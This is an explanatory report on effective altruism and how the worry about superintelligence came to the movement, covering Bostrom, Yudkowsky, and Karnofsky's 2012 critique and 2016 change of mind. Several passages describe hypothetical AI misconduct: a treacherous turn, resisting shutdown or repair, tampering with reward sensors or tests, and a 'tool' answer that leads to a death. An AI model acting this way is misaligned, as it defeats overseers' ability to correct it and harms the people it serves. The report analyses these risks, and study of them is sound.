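# Effective altruism, superintelligence risk and the response of machine-learning researchers

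## What is effective altruism, and what is the worry about superintelligence?

Effective altruism is a social movement, formed around 2009 to 2012, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how money and careers can do the most good. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. A person can care about either subject without the other, but the two became linked when many people in the movement came to think that a superintelligent system might kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. The movement then became the main early source of money and recruits for work on preventing these outcomes.

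### The movement

Effective altruism has its philosophical root in an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that they should save a child drowning in front of them, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer reasoned that they should then also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. An AFP explainer in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard describes two organisations that grew out of this idea. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

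The movement got its name on 3 December 2011, when seventeen people founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose it in a vote. They gave it no official definition. The most careful definition is in MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), which describes an intellectual project of working out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and a practical project of acting on the answers. This definition imposes no duty to give anything. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted no element of sacrifice in the definition. The wider membership is more inclined to see a duty. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 56.5 per cent called effective altruism a moral duty or obligation, and 37.7 per cent called it an opportunity. The respondents were self-selected, so the result is only suggestive.

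"Good" here means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally, though MacAskill treats even this definition as a working hypothesis. He also warns that "evidence" doesn't just mean randomised controlled trials. No trial can measure the probability that humanity goes extinct in the next two centuries, so he counts theoretical models and rigorous argument as part of the scientific method too. Trials support handing out malaria nets, but the case for worrying about superintelligence rested almost wholly on argument when the movement took it up, and a stricter standard of evidence would have excluded it.

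In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the basic ideas are uncontroversial, and complained that people confuse them with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. The Economist disagreed in October 2026, in an admiring but worried editorial that the Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It argued that effective altruists reduce ethics to an optimisation problem, and so give too little weight to keeping promises or looking after one's family. The two positions are partly about different things, since nothing in MacAskill's definition requires anyone to break a promise, and the editorial was describing how adherents tend to reason.

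By 2026 the movement included several distinct kinds of organisation. GiveWell and similar evaluators recommend charities. The organisation 80,000 Hours, named after the rough length of a working life, advises people on careers. The largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) lists several smaller funders, including Longview Philanthropy and the Navigation Fund, that work on AI risks, pandemic risks or the movement's own infrastructure.

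The Centre for Effective Altruism supports hundreds of student and city groups. National organisations can be tiny. EA Netherlands has two staff, who look after about 750 active members and some 16 local groups. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main conference series, EA Global, drew 2,943 different people to its three events in 2025. It also estimates that about 58,000 people "explored" the movement through the Centre's programmes that year, that 10,000 were actively involved and that 4,900 were starting to take substantial action. Reading three pages of a website is enough to count as exploring, and the figures leave out anyone who never uses the Centre's programmes. They still suggest a small movement, with thousands of committed people and tens of thousands who have shown some interest.

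Nobody is in charge of effective altruism. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thinks this is a good thing, though he told AFP that "sometimes the story doesn't get told" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The Centre is the closest thing to a headquarters, with 66 staff at the end of 2025 and operating costs of $21.8 million that year. Its chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar, describe its role in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) as stewardship, meaning setting common goals and steering towards them. The Centre can persuade, organise and fund, but it cannot expel anyone or settle what the movement believes. *Building sustainable momentum* also lists dependence on a single funder among the movement's risks, so influence may be uneven even without a leader.

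### Choosing a cause

Most donors pick a cause first and then look for a good charity within it. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) says the choice usually comes from personal experience, as when someone gives to education because of an inspiring teacher, or to cancer research because of a relative's diagnosis. Effective altruists try to compare causes with one another, which they call cause prioritisation. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* says that moving to a more pressing problem increases readers' impact more than any other step.

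The comparison usually runs on three criteria. Scale (or importance) is how many people a problem affects, and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money and attention the problem already gets. Tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring. One can write the three as factors of a single product:

*good per extra dollar = (good from solving the whole problem) × (share of it solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage by which one dollar raises the resources)*

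The units cancel, which is why people in the movement like the formula. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on one problem and $10 million on another. An extra $1 million raises spending on the first by 0.1 per cent and on the second by 10 per cent. By the formula, the extra money does more good on the second problem unless the first is a hundred times larger, a hundred times more tractable, or some combination of the two. But a problem may be neglected because capable people looked at it and found nothing useful to do, and for unfamiliar problems, estimates of the first two factors are often little better than guesses.

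The method has led the movement to three main causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals, and catastrophes that could affect the whole world, including those caused by AI. AI gets most of the publicity, including attacks from the Trump administration in 2026, but Zachary Robinson, the Centre's chief executive, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He added that global health and development had for many years received much more money than AI.

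Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Longtermists give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. In the standard illustration, the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a larger gap between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only the second war also prevents the existence of everyone who would have lived later.

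Effective altruism does not by definition include longtermism. MacAskill explains impartiality by comparing two possible worlds that contain exactly the same people. If each person in the first can be paired with someone equally well off in the second, the worlds are equally good. This test does not cover worlds with different numbers of people, which longtermists have to compare. The movement can therefore include both longtermists and "neartermists", as The Conversation's *What's effective altruism?* calls them. Worrying about AI does not require longtermism either, because anyone who expects a dangerous system within a few decades has reason to worry about people alive today.

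### Two neighbours

Effective altruism is distinct from the rationalist community, though journalists often confuse the two. The rationalists are an online and Bay Area community around LessWrong, a discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They are mainly interested in how to notice their own biases, reason with probabilities and act effectively on the result, while effective altruists start from the question of how to help. The groups are easy to confuse because many people belong to both, both give high priority to preventing human extinction, and Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. But some rationalists have no interest in charity, and many people who give a tenth of their income to malaria prevention have never read LessWrong.

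AI safety is a field of work, unlike the other two, which are communities. It covers research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI, mainly from highly capable systems. Many people in the field came from academic computer science, government or the companies and do not belong to the effective altruism movement. They still have routine contact with it, and attending its conferences does not imply membership. For example, MIT FutureTech, a university research group, sent a team to EA Global in London in May 2026, where they met people from the World Bank, the British government's AI safety institute and the movement's own organisations (MIT FutureTech, 2026).

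The size of the overlap is hard to estimate, because neither side keeps a membership roll and some people avoid the label. The movement's best-known young donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had run his cryptocurrency exchange FTX as a fraud, and after it collapsed in 2022 many people stopped using the name. Zach and Oscar mention a job candidate who had been reluctant to have effective altruism on her CV. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, though AFP reports that others consider him a key figure in its early days. Counting only people who describe themselves as effective altruists probably understates the movement's reach, while counting their friends, spouses and former flatmates, as some critics do, overstates it.

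### The argument about superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, including scientific creativity and social skill. The argument that such a system would be dangerous has many versions, most of which rest on five premises.

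1. People can build such systems. The brain is a physical object, and no known law of physics rules out an arrangement of matter that computes better. Bostrom points to the hardware: neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips run through billions of cycles, and anyone can copy software. This premise is empirical. A question of speed comes with it, because once AI systems do the work of improving AI, each advance might hasten the next. The name for such a rapid, self-reinforcing rise is an intelligence explosion. The argument does not strictly need one, but it would leave people much less time to notice a mistake.

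2. A system's intelligence does not fix its goals. Skill at reaching an end is one thing and the choice of end another, so a system could be brilliant and have almost any aim, however pointless it looks to humans. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis. It is a conceptual claim about which combinations of ability and goal are possible, and it leaves open which ones engineers are likely to produce.

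3. Goals are hard to specify. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and there are two ways to miss. The designers may describe the wrong thing, as when they reward a program for passing tests and it learns to tamper with the tests. Or they may describe the right thing and still fail to instil it, since modern systems acquire their dispositions through training and nobody writes those dispositions in by hand. How hard all this is in practice is an empirical matter.

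4. Most goals reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell shoes could both use more computers, and neither will reach its goal if someone switches it off. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent reasons to seek the same means. On this view nobody has to program in a fear of death. The core of the premise is conceptual, since it concerns what follows from pursuing a goal at all. Whether real systems pursue goals persistently enough for the point to apply to them is empirical.

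5. Humans could not correct a system that outmatches them. Engineers normally learn from failure: a bridge falls and the next one is better. Here the first serious failure might be the last, because a capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist repair, or to behave well until it could resist. Supporters often compare humans with other animals, whose fate now depends on a species with better brains. This is mainly an empirical premise, and it turns on how wide the gap in ability is, how fast it opens and what safeguards people have in place by then.

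Together, the premises lead to the conclusion that if people build superintelligence before they solve alignment, they run a serious risk of permanently losing control. The argument does not require the system to be malicious or conscious.

The argument's five premises form a chain, so doubts about them multiply. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, ends up at about 33 per cent for all five together. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance ends up at about 3 per cent. This partly explains the quarrels over the argument, since neither person sounds extreme on any single premise, yet one will think the matter an emergency and the other may not. A low figure for this argument doesn't mean that the risk from AI as a whole is low, because the argument describes only one route to disaster. People might use AI to make biological weapons,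 for instance. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it breaks down.

### Who counts as a machine-learning researcher

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In this report, machine-learning researchers are the academics who publish at the field's main conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the largest) and the scientists who do comparable work at companies, especially the frontier labs that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This definition excludes Bostrom, a philosopher, and Yudkowsky, who made his name as a writer. Some researchers may also be effective altruists, since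 a person can publish at NeurIPS and give a tenth of her salary to GiveWell's charities.

It is hard to say what counts as "mainstream" in machine learning. In 2019 MacAskill credited the movement with helping to make technical AI safety "a mainstream area of machine learning research", though many people in the field would have disputed that description at the time. In 2026 The Economist wrote that effective altruists had helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic and that they staffed the leading AI companies. Someone who was well outside the mainstream for worrying about superintelligence in 2014 might by then have been running a team at one of the companies that define it, without having changed their opinions. So when the mainstream appears to have moved towards the movement's view, researchers may have changed their minds, or more people who already agreed may have joined the field.

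## How did the worry about superintelligence reach the movement?

The worry predates the movement by about sixty years. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip humans, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could beat the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

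The argument doesn't rule out that improvements could get harder to find faster than the designers get cleverer, in which case the explosion would fizzle out. Nobody could test this in 1965, and academics mostly left the idea alone for decades. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a long article about it, which attracted plenty of interest. He later answered 26 commentaries on the article in *The Singularity*.

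### The transhumanists

In the meantime, the people who took Good seriously were mostly transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. In the 1990s many of them met on the mailing list of the Extropians, a libertarian group around the philosopher Max More. The Extropians wanted technology to advance faster and saw superintelligence mainly as something to hope for. Yudkowsky was a regular on the list as a teenager. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, intending to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he had decided that such a system would not be benevolent by default, and the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI.

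Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral researcher at Antwerp, has written the most detailed critical account of this period. In *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), a working paper, she calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that the transhumanists found that their optimism put people off, so they began to talk about safety while still promoting the same technologies. Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to stress safety and fairness and to win public support. This shows that one transhumanist gave tactical advice, but not that Yudkowsky's fear was a tactic. Yudkowsky had given up his own original plan because of that fear.

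Her claim about the vocabulary is better supported. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Effective altruists ask the same question, and the institute was asking it five years before GiveWell was founded. The institute answered that a superintelligence would solve cancer, hunger and poverty, so helping to build one was the best use of a charitable dollar.

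### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, brought these ideas into academic philosophy. In a 2002 paper, he introduced the term "existential risk". "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argued that a utilitarian should care about existential risk more than about anything else.

The second paper starts from how many people could live if humanity spread through the nearby galaxies. On Bostrom's estimate, which counts minds running on computers, getting there one second earlier would add more than 10²⁹ lives. Bostrom argues that philanthropists should nonetheless put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speeding up technology. If the future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose one per cent of it, and so, in expectation, would a one-point rise in the probability that humanity dies out first. Cutting existential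 risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, and no research programme will speed things up by nearly that much. Bostrom concluded that the utilitarian's rule "maximise expected utility" simplifies to "minimise existential risk".

The conclusion depends on the contested premise that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to losing one. Readers who reject this premise can ignore the number 10²⁹, but for those who accept it, the scale of the problem far outweighs the other factors in the comparison of causes. People who already compared charities by lives saved per dollar were unusually well prepared to follow the calculation.

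In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It closed in April 2024, blaming "administrative headwinds" from the university in a statement (Ough 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*).

### How the two groups met

Toby Ord met Bostrom in 2003, when both had just arrived in Oxford, and Ord thinks Bostrom told him about existential risk that same day. They were collaborating by 2004, three years before Ord had the idea for Giving What We Can. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he had that idea, and Bostrom helped to make the organization's first logo. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) collects the dates of these early contacts. Ord credits another acquaintance, Jason Matheny, with showing him how to compare charities using public-health statistics. In 2006 Matheny was already arguing that reducing existential risk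 was the most cost-effective way for donors to save lives.

Much of the rest happened online. Ord first proposed Giving What We Can on Felicifia, a small utilitarian forum, and 80,000 Hours got its name from a discussion there. The same people read Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before he started LessWrong. In Oxford, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Bostrom's institute later had offices in the same building. By 2013, an Effective Altruism Summit in the Bay Area had brought the charity evaluators and the people worried about AI together in person. In January 2014, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he knew Karnofsky's views on existential risk mostly from the summit, according to the transcript of the *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014).

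The groups also shared a willingness to take self-taught people seriously. One effective altruist interviewed for *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) said that everybody in the movement was self-taught: hedge-fund people had started GiveWell, philosophers had started Giving What We Can, and Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school. People who thought two financiers could evaluate charities better than aid professionals were not going to dismiss Yudkowsky for lacking a degree.

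### Karnofsky's critique

GiveWell was more suspicious of the subject. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but it did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to give. A year later, Karnofsky argued the point with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, and GiveWell (2011) published the exchange. Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it began to misbehave. Karnofsky thought some of the institute's work was like designing Facebook before anyone had a computer.

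On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky posted his full verdict, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong (Karnofsky, 2012). He began by restating the institute's argument that someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. The institute held that the result would be a catastrophe unless the AGI's goals fit what humans want, so somebody needed a theory of Friendliness before the first AGI ran.

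Karnofsky first objected that the theory would not prevent a disaster. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if anyone switched on a Friendly AGI designed by the institute, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that it was safe. The formal definition of safety might leave something out, or the machine's model of the world might contain a flaw that showed up only after the machine had changed the world a great deal. His underlying reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

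Next, Karnofsky accused the institute of ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool. It plans routes better than any human, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can take or ignore. In his scheme, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate the two steps, he expected that they could build an AGI that was only a tool. Such an AGI would have no motive to deceive anyone, and people could use it to study safety by experiment. He thought the institute was promoting the more dangerous design by treating every AGI as an agent.

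He answered some objections in advance. He argued that a tool could help improve its own code for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. People who built agents anyway, in a race for power, would be ignoring ordinary caution, and he saw no reason to think they would apply a theory of Friendliness. The world would instead need security measures against them.

Finally, he thought the institute's scenario needed too many specific things to happen. Specialised programs might transform the world long before AGI and make today's theories useless. Or intelligence and friendliness might always develop together in practice, because engineers judge a program like Siri by whether it helps people. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the Friendly/Unfriendly distinction would prove irrelevant or close to meaningless.

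Despite these objections, Karnofsky accepted that an all-powerful agent would very probably be a disaster, and was more pessimistic about it than the institute was. He also listed the doubts outsiders usually raise, such as whether AGI is near, how powerful it would be and whether it might bargain with humans instead of attacking them. He wrote that if those had been the only objections, he would have found the institute's case strong.

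In the second half of the post, Karnofsky criticised the organisation. He wrote that it had few impressive endorsements. Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil supported it, but he had not seen either of them endorse its argument. It avoided tests of its ability. Its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational, but they didn't have the achievements one would expect of such people, and they spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget.

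Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify paying. The same reasoning would justify giving to any charity that claimed the stakes were high enough. Yet he called existential risk a promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund until better organisations came along.

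### The replies

The post became LessWrong's most-upvoted article up to then, according to the Alignment Forum page *Holden Karnofsky*. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and said the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered.

Yudkowsky responded to the tool argument in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He argued that the trouble starts when someone turns the English phrase "just show the user a plan" into mathematics. The system has to choose which explanation to show, so it needs some measure of a good explanation. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that he will certainly die soon, the patient kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost. The system has only given information, and its prediction was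 accurate.

He also doubted that people could check a superhuman plan. If a system proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, humans may be unable to confirm that the protein folds as claimed. He did not accept that software naturally waits for human approval before acting. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without consulting anyone, because getting human approval often isn't worth the trouble. Since building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent, he thought there was a case for having specialists either way.

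Karnofsky answered in the comments with a concrete design based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent. The program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, and people would adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its own sensory inputs, by means that no human could interpret, so nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. I think Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, but it matters less than it seems to because nobody was going to build AIXI.

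Muehlhauser covered the rest in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He conceded many of the organisational failings and said he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could eventually audit the books. On the tool question, he pointed to incentives and argued that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent. He doubted that governments could ban the research, because it needs only a few computers, whereas a nuclear weapon needs rare material that inspectors can track.

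The chatbots of the early 2020s looked a lot like Karnofsky's tools. They answered only when asked, and they were useful across a huge range of subjects. So he was right that general ability doesn't require an agent and that people would get to experiment with tools first. But developers then connected the same models to browsers, code and other software and let them work through long tasks in a loop, and companies now sell these products as agents. In Karnofsky's terms, developers replaced "explain" with "execute". They did so because, as Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had argued, waiting for human approval is slow and customers will pay for work that gets done.

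Both sides also pictured a program whose instructions people had written and could read. Modern models learn from data, and no line of code separates the calculation from the display. Calling such a system a "tool" describes how someone is using it, but explains little about what happens inside it. Karnofsky's assurance that a tool could have no reason to mislead is therefore much weaker. His remark about Siri has held up better, since companies now train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, although raters may prefer an answer that isn't honest.

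### The book of 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Few of its arguments were new to readers of LessWrong, and Muehlhauser had predicted two years earlier that it would cover very little of what the two institutes had worked out in conversation. But the book, published by Oxford University Press, brought together in one volume arguments many of which had existed only in conversations and blog posts.

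Bostrom sorted the possibilities, which made them easier to argue about. He treated fast and slow intelligence explosions separately. He distinguished methods that limit what a system can do from methods that shape its goals, and described how each could fail. He named the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong. He also discussed Karnofsky's tools, warning that a powerful enough search for solutions might find a plan nobody intended or start planning like an agent itself. LessWrong's reading group on the book reached the passage on tools on 30 December.

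The endorsements that Karnofsky had found lacking in 2012 now came, but for the book rather than the institute. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014 and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it the following year. Neither was an AI researcher, so the cover praise from Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, was more significant. Many other AI researchers were unpersuaded. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had for some time seen Pascal's Mugging as his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters, but by 2016 he had changed his mind about many of his other disagreements with them.

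### Did the movement drift?

Most accounts say the movement drifted away from its early focus on helping people now alive. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) says it started with two small Oxford charities and needs to "rediscover humanism". The academic *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* traces the movement to charity evaluators who were helping people now alive. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine in Philadelphia, describes early debates about deworming, trachoma surgery and bed nets. Taillandier and colleagues, who interviewed people in the movement, write that many of its organisations shifted from global poverty to AI risk. Peter Singer has voiced growing alarm about the shift since 2019.

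Gleiberman rejects this history. In her discussion paper she argues that AI risk was there from the start, "hidden in plain sight", while the leaders advertised poverty to the public. She followed the movement's forums for four years without taking part and analysed 4,836 documents. (Some critics go further and place the movement in a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL.)

She is largely right about the dates, at least about Oxford. Ord's case alone rules out the account in which the charity founders came across Bostrom years later. MacAskill wrote approvingly of existential risk as a cause in 2010, and 80,000 Hours included it in its mission from its start in 2011. Nick Beckstead founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 and talked to the press about poverty, while his doctoral work turned to the far future.

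These dates can't establish a motive. Beckstead may simply have cared about both causes, and a reporter's questions about a poverty pledge will draw answers about poverty. In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising group prioritised the long-term future but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". This is Gleiberman's most incriminating quotation, but it is about one organisation. She interviewed nobody, because she expected guarded answers, and she concentrated on posts by leaders and core members, which tell us less about everybody else. She grants that the longtermists are sincere, and that the leadership endorsed AI safety more openly from about 2016 or 2017, to the dismay of some members.

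GiveWell, one of the two organisations to which she traces the movement, fits her account badly, because its co-founder advised people in 2012 not to fund the main charity working on AI risk. Giving What We Can's pledge in 2011 committed members to fighting poverty in developing countries, so the money it raised really was for that purpose.

MacAskill observed in 2012 that new members tended to begin with poverty or animal suffering, then heard the arguments about existential risk and often accepted them. Gleiberman takes this as evidence of a funnel. It equally describes members drifting one at a time, within a movement whose founders already knew where the arguments led. The ideas and several of the key people were there at the beginning. The order of priorities changed later, as did how openly the leaders talked about it.

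Singer's 2015 book, *The Most Good You Can Do*, fits both histories. Its final chapter discusses Bostrom's argument and MIRI's case for Friendly AI at some length, so the worry was public. But Singer presented it as the sort of thing philosophers like to discuss, and told readers who thought it led in strange directions to "never mind".

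## Why did the movement come to rank AI above other causes?

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Four years earlier he had told donors not to fund the main charity working on them. Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell and was becoming the movement's largest funder, so his reasons for changing his mind mattered.

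### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky described his change of mind briefly in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and at length in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and could see their logic, but he hesitated because almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed the experts had a strong rebuttal and weren't bothering to give it. By 2012 his best guess was that the rebuttal was his own distinction between tools and agents.

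In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in AI risk, or kept quiet for fear of looking unserious, but they didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky skimmed it and thought it a clearer version of what MIRI had been saying for years without much success, so he expected researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, it drew a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and none of the researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky read used the tool argument.

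The last big change came in early 2015, with reports from a conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Karnofsky concluded from the open letter that followed the conference that the hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist, though he did not take the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom.

Developments in machine learning also weakened his old position. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, looked like it might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large networks on data, produced systems whose workings were extremely hard to understand. In 2012 he had thought both developments unlikely.

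Karnofsky mostly learned why the experts had been silent. He had counted their silence against the worry, then found that many of them had never thought about the question. This removed an objection without showing that the risk was large. He decided that no academic field could be considered the authority on the subject. In future, he would give less weight to a lack of expert endorsement and more to ideas that excited effective altruists. A funder with this policy will find some neglected truths early, but will also be more likely to accept mistakes that nobody has yet had a reason to refute. Karnofsky wrote that he wasn't certain he had been right to change.

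### The 2016 case

The announcement depended on a forecast about "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system would probably qualify if it could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, at about the same cost as human workers, or if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other world-changing technology. Neither kind of system has to be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

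He put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10 per cent or more. He had moderate confidence in this estimate, and high confidence that a thorough investigation would put the probability at 1 per cent or more.

In a survey of prominent AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that by 2024 a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought, and he relied more on long conversations with three young researchers who were also his friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed important kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list was not obviously long, and no item clearly needed decades of trial and error. The group's combined opinions pointed to a probability of 10 per cent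 or higher.

Readers could not check any of this, because the conversations were private and the list was unpublished. Karnofsky admitted that he could not expect to convince readers and that his advisers were not a representative sample. Two of the advisers, Amodei and Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. Still, the forecast was modest, and similar forecasts have held up well. Even The Economist's critical editorial, which the Hindustan Times republished, called the movement's record of predicting rapid AI progress impressive.

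In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky then applied the criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. On importance, he expected AI to do more good than harm overall. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would take precautions, but he thought it likely enough to matter, given the stakes. He also worried that terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse powerful systems.

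As an example of a possible accident, he described a reinforcement learner with access to the real world. It could maximise its reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, then preventing anyone from switching it off or repairing it. This would correctly solve the problem its designers had set. The system might behave this way only once it was sophisticated enough to discover the strategy, so it could pass every test beforehand.

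The cause looked neglected because only a few organisations worked on it. Most of them had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff were much involved in mainstream machine learning. Karnofsky knew of only one other private funder of comparable size, Elon Musk.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think that safety work done today would be useless, because transformative AI would rest on methods nobody had invented yet. This objection was weaker if such AI might arrive within 20 years. He had also come across technical problems that researchers could already work on, such as getting a system to learn what people value by watching them. Even if the early research produced nothing useful, it would train people who could do better work later.

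The 2016 post lists many objections that critics have made since. Karnofsky feared that he was in an echo chamber of friends and effective altruists. He also worried that publicity might lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the whole subject. He had asked 35 researchers to talk with him, and 25 did. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, but a few prominent people he suspected of being sceptical had declined to talk. He described the decision as a bet. That year it mainly put senior staff's time at stake, because few grants were ready to make.

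### An illustrative calculation

The 2016 post doesn't estimate lives saved per dollar, but such an estimate could favour AI. Suppose that $10 million of safety research lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million, an invented number. With 8 billion people alive, the research saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. GiveWell's estimates for its top charities have mostly been between $3,000 and $5,500 a life in recent years, so on this assumption the research saves more lives per dollar.

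| Fall in extinction risk from $10 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 4 million | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $125,000 |

The result depends on the first column, the reduction in extinction risk, which nobody can measure. GiveWell can draw on trials in which some villages got bed nets and others didn't, but safety research can't be tested this way because everyone faces the same risk of extinction. The best anyone can do is break the number into parts and guess each one. If the risk of extinction from AI is 5 per cent, $10 billion of good work would remove a tenth of it, and a $10 million grant buys a thousandth of that benefit, then the grant lowers the risk by five in a million and saving a life costs $250. Someone else might put the risk at 0.1 per cent and think the $10 billion would remove only a hundredth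 of it. The grant would then lower the risk by one in 100 million, and saving a life would cost $125,000. An intelligent person could hold either set of guesses.

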